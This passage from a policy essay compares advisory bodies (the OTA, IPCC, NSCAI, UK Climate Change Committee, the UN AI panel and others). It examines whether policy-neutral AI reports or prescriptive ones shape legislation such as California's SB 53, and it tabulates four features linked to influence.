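How people talk about the subject shows some signs of changing. Several participants in the Brookings discussion were encouraged by the Geneva meeting, and the summary credits the panel with giving the UN a diagnosis that went beyond capacity-building to safety and security. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, one speaker used the panel's percentages on computing power to make their own argument that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence". On this view, the countries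 and companies with the most computing power also have more influence over which risks people measure and which languages they test.

Campaigners can use these reports too. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* advises civil society groups to follow the panel's assessments and urge national delegations to take strong positions on transparency and accountability.

The second Dialogue, in May 2027, will be a better test of whether governments use the panel's findings. Its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to seek agreement among governments on priority areas for international AI governance, in time for a UN review that September. The Center on International Cooperation suggests they use the panel's work to guide the consultations and the structure of the meeting. The findings could then influence the agenda before governments set it. This opportunity may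 not last, because the panel has a three-year term but the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session.

### When evidence becomes a reason to wait

The main objection to giving lawmakers evidence without advice is that a government can respond to a long account of what nobody knows by asking for more research. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a broader version of this objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence, but they argue that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much of it before regulating.

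Evidence builds up faster for some AI risks than for others. Companies can choose what to disclose about their own models. Researchers can measure some harms, such as biased answers, more easily than a gradual loss of public trust, and they cannot count cases of a disaster that has never happened. A legislator who acts only on strong evidence will therefore focus on the risks that are easy to study. The three authors also pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for better evidence to delay regulation.

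Their objection concerns how governments use evidence, and a neutral report doesn't have to encourage delay. Both the international report and the UN Panel's report explicitly warn that conclusive evidence may come too late. But a neutral report cannot recommend what to do before that evidence arrives, when hesitant legislators most need help.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in 2024 shows that a published summary of the evidence doesn't prevent delays while officials seek more evidence. The interim international report had been public for four months when he asked for more empirical analysis. He wasn't necessarily using evidence as an excuse, because the report could not settle how quickly AI would improve and he had other objections to the bill. The study he then commissioned moved the process forward, but it set out what the state could do as well as the evidence.

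Bommasani and colleagues agree with Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell on much, despite their dispute over "evidence-based" policy. Bommasani's group defends the term, but interprets evidence broadly and argues that policy can produce it. Casper's group likewise wants governments' first regulatory goal to be finding and studying AI's risks, and proposed 15 measures for this purpose, including model registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis. Casper's group worries more that opponents of regulation will use appeals to evidence to delay it.

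Policies that generate evidence are a good way to act under uncertainty, because many of them are worth having whether the risks turn out to be large or small. They have drawbacks, such as extra work for companies and the possible exposure of trade secrets, and they can become another way to delay. SB 53 requires the state to send legislators an annual summary of critical safety incidents starting on 1 January 2027, but it does not specify which incidents, or how many, should lead to stricter rules. If legislators never decide what evidence would change their minds, they can keep asking for reports for years without acting.

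A report that recommends no policy could explain which observations would make a risk more or less likely, and how soon researchers could expect to have them. Legislators would still decide how to respond, but they would find it harder to postpone the decision indefinitely without giving a reason.

### Influence that leaves few traces

Conceptual use is slow because it affects how officials think about a problem before anyone drafts a bill. In 2025, a staff member might read about AI malfunctions in a report, describe them to a new legislator in 2027, and see a bill on the subject in 2029. By then the idea may seem like common sense, and nobody will think to cite the report. Some effects never produce a document, as when a legislator reads that the evidence for a risk is weak and decides not to introduce a bill.

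A distinctive phrase such as "evidence dilemma" is easier to trace than an idea. After the January 2025 edition, the phrase appeared in the California report in June and the committee's analysis in September. The UN Panel described an almost identical "evidence challenge" in July 2026, and Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé used the original term in December.

But most of these documents have a personal or institutional link to the international report. Bommasani had helped to write it, Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel, and the OECD article promotes a guide that Mila supported. These documents may show mainly that colleagues kept using their own term. Only the committee's staff have no obvious connection to the report, so their analysis is the best evidence that outsiders found the phrase useful.

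Which report seems more influential can also depend on what is counted. Counting the measures credited to each report in the committee's analysis gives several for the California report and none for the international one. Counting the staff's footnotes puts the international report slightly ahead, but it gives a definition of AGI, which the bill never uses, the same weight as advice that helped shape a legal duty.

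Nobody knows how much counts of enacted measures underestimate the influence of neutral reports. The effect could be large, or staff might have found the same facts elsewhere and written nearly the same analysis. A legislature could learn more by briefing some of its staff on a new edition a few months before the rest. Before the second group is briefed, it could ask both groups which risks they consider serious and what they would want a bill to cover. This would show whether the report changed how staff think, but not whether it changed any legislator's vote.

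## What happened to other advisory bodies

The California report and the International AI Safety Report differ in too many ways to show how much advice itself matters. Other expert bodies worked with other mixes of mandate, client and timing, and their records suggest four features that might explain what governments adopt:

- a client with the power to act on the report;
- a decision that the client is about to make;
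- advice that a drafter can put straight into a law, treaty or budget;
- a duty on the client to respond.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to inform legislators early about the good and bad effects of new technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains that the office could compare alternative programmes and estimate their effects, but did not recommend specific policies. In Pielke's terms, it was an honest broker. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw its work. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

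Politics had a lot to do with this design. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, recounts that critics in the 1970s mocked technology assessment as "technology arrestment" because they expected it to lead to regulation. Legislators also wanted to protect their own authority. When the bill reached the House floor, the Republican Delbert Latta objected that a committee report had called the office's board a "policymaking body". John Davis, who was responsible for the bill, immediately agreed that the phrase was unfortunate. The bill's supporters had already begun to present the office as only a source of information.

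The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, explained the office's neutrality as a strategy for survival. A president has reason to reward loyal advisers, but Congress has two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees, and any of them may gain or lose power at the next election. Experts who please one faction may soon have to answer to its opponents, so they do better by offending nobody. The office's history fits this account. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), one director lasted less than a year after Congress disliked where he was taking the office, and his successor, John Gibbons, kept it out of controversy. By 1991, a joint project of a conservative and a centrist think tank found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands on policy.

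Even so, some conservatives accused the office of bias after it published a sceptical study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit the plan, and Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on it "pernicious and distorted". Representative Rush Holt later replied that the office had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. The study made no recommendations, but it still upset the plan's supporters because its finding alone was enough to damage their case.

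A new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 as part of a promise to shrink government, starting with Congress. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort in the House, praised the office's "invaluable service" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Critics also complained that its reports could take 18 months or more and often arrived after Congress had decided. In 1979, a senator had already relayed his colleagues' complaint that most of its studies were gathering dust in a warehouse.

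Neutrality may have kept the OTA open for two decades, but Bimber noted that it had a less formal place in policymaking than its sister agencies did. One of them, the Congressional Budget Office, makes no policy recommendations either, but it has survived every change of majority since the 1970s. The budget process requires its cost estimates for most bills that committees approve, so legislators would notice its absence within days. They could ignore the OTA's technology assessments without breaking any rule.

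Congress never repealed the law that set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and it has partly rebuilt the office's function elsewhere. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, opened a science and technology unit and planned to expand it to 140 analysts, close to the OTA's legal maximum of 143 staff.

### The IPCC and the climate treaties

The IPCC, which also promises neutrality, has a much stronger record. Bommasani points out that each of its six assessments has been closely tied to international climate policy. The first was published in 1990, two years before governments agreed on the UN climate convention. The second preceded the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emission targets for developed countries, and the fifth preceded the Paris Agreement of 2015, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C.

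The IPCC had an advantage that the OTA usually lacked, because governments coordinated their negotiations with its assessments. Governments also approve each summary before using it. Bommasani explains that negotiators are then not supposed to reopen its content in the climate talks, which gives the summary a "perceived binding force". Delegates can therefore discuss who should cut emissions without first debating whether the planet is warming.

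The panel's contribution was very large but mostly conceptual, and its assessments did not supply the terms of the treaties. The Kyoto Protocol's decision to set binding targets only for developed countries did not follow from climate science, and the United States never ratified it. Governments may also have asked for assessments because they already intended to negotiate, in which case the panel had less influence than the order of events suggests.

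Governments' acceptance of the IPCC also has limits. At the UN climate talks in December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" its report on 1.5°C of warming, even though governments had requested the report in Paris. In January 2026 the Trump administration, which disliked what the panel's findings implied, announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC. The OTA had lost government support for the same reason.

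### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to recommend how the United States should use AI for defence and security, and chose 12 of its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Its 756-page final report, published in March 2021, came with draft bills for Congress and draft executive orders for the president.

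Congress put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence act of December 2020, by the commission's own count, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). The final report came three months later, but the commission had published recommendations as it went along, so legislators did not have to wait for it. Many of the measures were modest. One directed the Pentagon to recruit AI specialists through an existing exchange programme with industry, and another moved its Joint AI Center higher up the chain of command.

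The choice of bill also helped, because hardly any member of Congress would vote against an entire defence authorisation act to stop a staff exchange. Congress passes one of these acts every year, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe it as one of the few bills that Congress must pass. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) gives the length of that year's bill as 4,517 pages.

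The commission also had support in Congress. Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, who had led the effort to create it, were by 2021 the chairman and senior Republican of a House subcommittee that dealt with military technology. Stefanik told a conference that they were proud of having put many of its recommendations into law, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. After the final report, the commissioners planned to spend six months working with Congress, the White House and the Pentagon to get it implemented, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The next defence act required the defence secretary to report to Congress every year on the commission's recommendations for the department, according to ETO AGORA's summary, *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*.

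The commission had less success with its expensive recommendations. It wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. Three years later, in May 2024, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Senate's bipartisan AI Working Group, still urged Congress to reach that figure as soon as possible.

The commission succeeded in Congress without winning broad trust. Its members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell cloud computing and could gain from its advice. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute called it an "extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body", and a privacy group won a lawsuit that forced the commission to release documents. Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, replied that most commissioners came from outside the technology industry and that the work had bipartisan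 support. To get measures into a defence act, the commission apparently needed the confidence of legislators on the relevant committees more than it needed the trust of its critics.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body on cybersecurity, did equally well in the same defence act. The FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, wrote that Congress was about to adopt 25 of the commission's 52 legislative recommendations. Sitting legislators had co-chaired the commission, so some of the people it advised had also helped write its advice. Two commissions on different subjects succeeded through the same bill, which suggests that their success owed much to the annual defence act.

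Counts of implemented recommendations can later fall, as the cybersecurity commission's did. In *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, Ma (2025) judged that the government had fully implemented about 35% of the commission's 82 original recommendations, down from 48% a year earlier. Agencies can stop doing what a commission recommended even if nobody repeals the law.

### The House task force and the draft treaties

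In December 2024 a bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives published a 253-page report on AI. It contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). Legislators wrote it for their colleagues, so it should have led to a good deal of legislation if recommendations were enough to do that.

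There is little sign that it did. The clearest way to check is to compare the report with what Congress did next:

- **Intimate images.** The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The task force wanted victims of such content to have better tools, but senators had introduced the bill six months before the report.
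- **Defence.** The defence act for 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, by Basumallik and colleagues' count. Many of them promote wider use of AI, which the task force also favoured. So did the Pentagon and the NSCAI, and a general aim in common is weak evidence of influence.
- **State laws.** The task force advised Congress to study existing federal and state rules on AI before deciding whether to override the states. Five months later, the House voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years without waiting for such a study. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

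The task force released its report at a bad time. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted that Republicans were about to take full control of Congress and the White House. The old Congress had only days of work left, and the new leaders had not asked for the report. Many of the recommendations were also for Congress to support, monitor or explore something, which gives little guidance to anyone drafting a bill. They covered subjects from farming to health care, so no single bill could include them all.

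Clear drafting does not make up for the lack of a government that has asked for the text, though. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties that researchers and campaigners had published since 2023. Some are very precise. Three of them would regulate models above 10^21, 10^23 and 10^25 training operations respectively, and one draft treaty would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold. No group of governments had asked for these proposals or was negotiating an agreement that could use them, and none of the proposals has become a treaty.

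### The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations in September 2024. The first two were to create an international scientific panel and to hold a regular policy dialogue among governments.

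Governments committed to both within days, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. That was too little time to negotiate the text in response to the final report, but the advisory body had published an interim report in December 2023, and its members had consulted widely while diplomats were drafting the compact. As with the NSCAI, the early versions of the advice probably mattered more than the finished report.

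The other five recommendations had mixed results. The UN now has an office for digital technologies that resembles the AI office the advisory body proposed, but it grew out of an existing office. The body also wanted a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and skills, but in the compact governments only asked Guterres to develop options for voluntary financing. Governments were again more willing to accept new meetings and reports than to commit to paying for something.

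The advisory body, which made policy recommendations, thus led to the creation of the UN Panel, which may not make any. The difference is understandable, because the advisory body made its recommendations once and then closed, and governments could accept or reject each one. A permanent panel with the right to give advice would have put pressure on them every year. The sequence also shows one way to use both designs, with a temporary group to propose institutions and a permanent one to keep the evidence up to date.

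### The UK Climate Change Committee

Britain's Climate Change Committee is a permanent body that provides both evidence and advice. Parliament created it in the Climate Change Act 2008, which also set a long-term target for cutting emissions. The committee recommends *carbon budgets*, legal limits on the country's emissions over five-year periods. Most of its advice is a conditional recommendation, because Parliament has chosen the goal and the committee works out how fast emissions have to fall to meet it.

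The Act requires ministers to propose each budget to Parliament about 12 years before it begins. They may choose a different figure from the one the committee advised, but they must then publish their reasons. The committee also reports on progress every summer, and the government has to answer by mid-October.

Ministers from several governments adopted the recommended level for each of the first six budgets. A week after the IPCC published its 2018 report on 1.5°C, ministers asked the committee whether the long-term target should change. In May 2019 the committee recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and this became law by the end of June. The IPCC's policy-neutral report supplied the evidence for the specific target that the committee's prescriptive report recommended. The international AI report and the California report contributed to SB 53 in much the same way.

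The committee's record on delivery is weaker. In July 2024 it found credible plans for only a third of the emission cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. The duty to respond requires ministers to explain themselves, but not to build power lines or replace boilers. Setting a limit that begins in 12 years is also much easier for a minister than enforcing one now.

The legal duty has not kept the committee out of party politics either. Parliament passed the Act almost unanimously, and a Conservative government adopted the net zero target. But in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. Because the law requires ministers to answer the committee's advice, they cannot quietly ignore it, which gives them a stronger reason to attack the law.

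### Consensus as a separate job

In his 2025 proposal for NeurIPS, the AI research conference, Bommasani suggests a different kind of body, which would establish what experts agree on. He treats this as separate from producing evidence or summarising it. He would not give the job to Bengio's team, whose summary already takes more than a hundred people many months.

He suggests starting with cheap trials. NeurIPS could set up a permanent working group, invite papers that try to settle disputed questions, or hold debates and survey researchers before and after the conference. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, so a survey could reach far more researchers than any panel.

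His two examples are questions that regulators already face. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed on which tests qualify. They also disagree about whether laws should use compute thresholds. An agreed list of reliable tests could affect how companies comply with the law, even if it included no policy recommendations. The Act leaves room for such a list, much as the US budget process has a place for cost estimates.

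Bommasani answers two objections. The first is that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that researchers already submit papers on AI policy to NeurIPS, and that he has chosen questions that depend mainly on technical expertise. The second is that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists once did too, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on how to measure them.

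He also admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies, which have a stake in which tests regulators adopt. He would manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers. Those rules may not be enough, because they rely on conflicted reviewers stepping aside, and a large share of the field works for the companies that the tests would cover. Consensus also tends to produce mild conclusions, as Ressa warned about the UN Panel. NeurIPS would probably have the least to offer on extreme risks, which worry some legislators most, because AI experts disagree most about them.

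### The four features compared

The table adds the California report to the other cases. The entries are judgments, and some could reasonably go the other way.

| Body | Client with power to act | Pending decision | Draftable advice | Duty to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Yes | Sometimes, but reports often came late | No | No | Some influence on debates and laws, then closure |
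| IPCC | Yes | Yes, climate treaties | No | No | Shared evidence for the negotiations |
| NSCAI | Yes | Yes, every year | Yes | Later, for the Pentagon only | 19 recommendations in one act |
| House task force | Partly | No | Mostly not | No | Little that anyone can trace to it |
| Draft AI treaties | No | No | Yes | No | None adopted |
| UN advisory body | Partly | Yes, the Global Digital Compact | Yes, for new institutions | No | Two of seven recommendations adopted almost at once |
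| Climate Change Committee | Yes | Yes, on a legal timetable | Yes, a number | Yes | First six carbon budgets set as advised |
| California report | Yes | Yes, SB 53 | In places | No | Several recommendations in the law, often weakened |

Whether a body gave advice explains little of its effect by itself. The House task force gave a great deal of advice and had less visible effect than the IPCC, which gave none. Whether a decision was pending best distinguishes the bodies that had an effect from those that did not. Every body with a pending decision clearly affected the outcome, and the two in the table without one had almost no visible effect. A powerful client also matters, but the OTA had one for 23 years, and its reports often did not arrive when its client was deciding.

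Parts of a report seem more likely to survive if they can easily be written into law. Governments copied institutions, figures and short lists, such as the three considerations for choosing a threshold in SB 53. This puts policy-neutral reports at a disadvantage. But even well-drafted text has no effect unless someone adopts it, as the draft treaties show.

The evidence on a duty to respond comes mostly from one British committee. Congress adopted the NSCAI's recommendations before it required the Pentagon to respond to them, so that duty can't explain the adoption. Such a duty probably does more to keep officials' attention on advice after the initial interest fades, when most commissions have closed. It could also work for reports that make no recommendations. A law could require ministers to say which findings they accept and what they intend to do about them.

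The table leaves out cost, which may matter as much as any factor it includes. Proposals for research money, a global fund and annual audits in California all ran into trouble, while proposals for staff exchanges, new panels and distant targets were adopted. An advisory body can therefore get a high adoption rate by recommending measures that require little.

Political will could also explain much of the pattern. Governments tend to commission advice, schedule decisions and listen to experts when they already want to act. In the NSCAI's *Final Report*, Bajraktari thanked members of Congress and their staff, who "worked closely with us to accelerate our government's adoption of AI". Those legislators might have passed similar measures without a commission.

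Eight cases are far too few to separate these explanations, because four features that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways. The sample is also skewed toward well-known bodies, most of which are known because something came of their work or because their closure caused an argument. Dozens of other commissions published reports that are now forgotten. All the national examples come from the United States and Britain. A fairer study would take every advisory commission that one legislature created over, say, 20 years, and record the four features of each before looking up what became of its advice.
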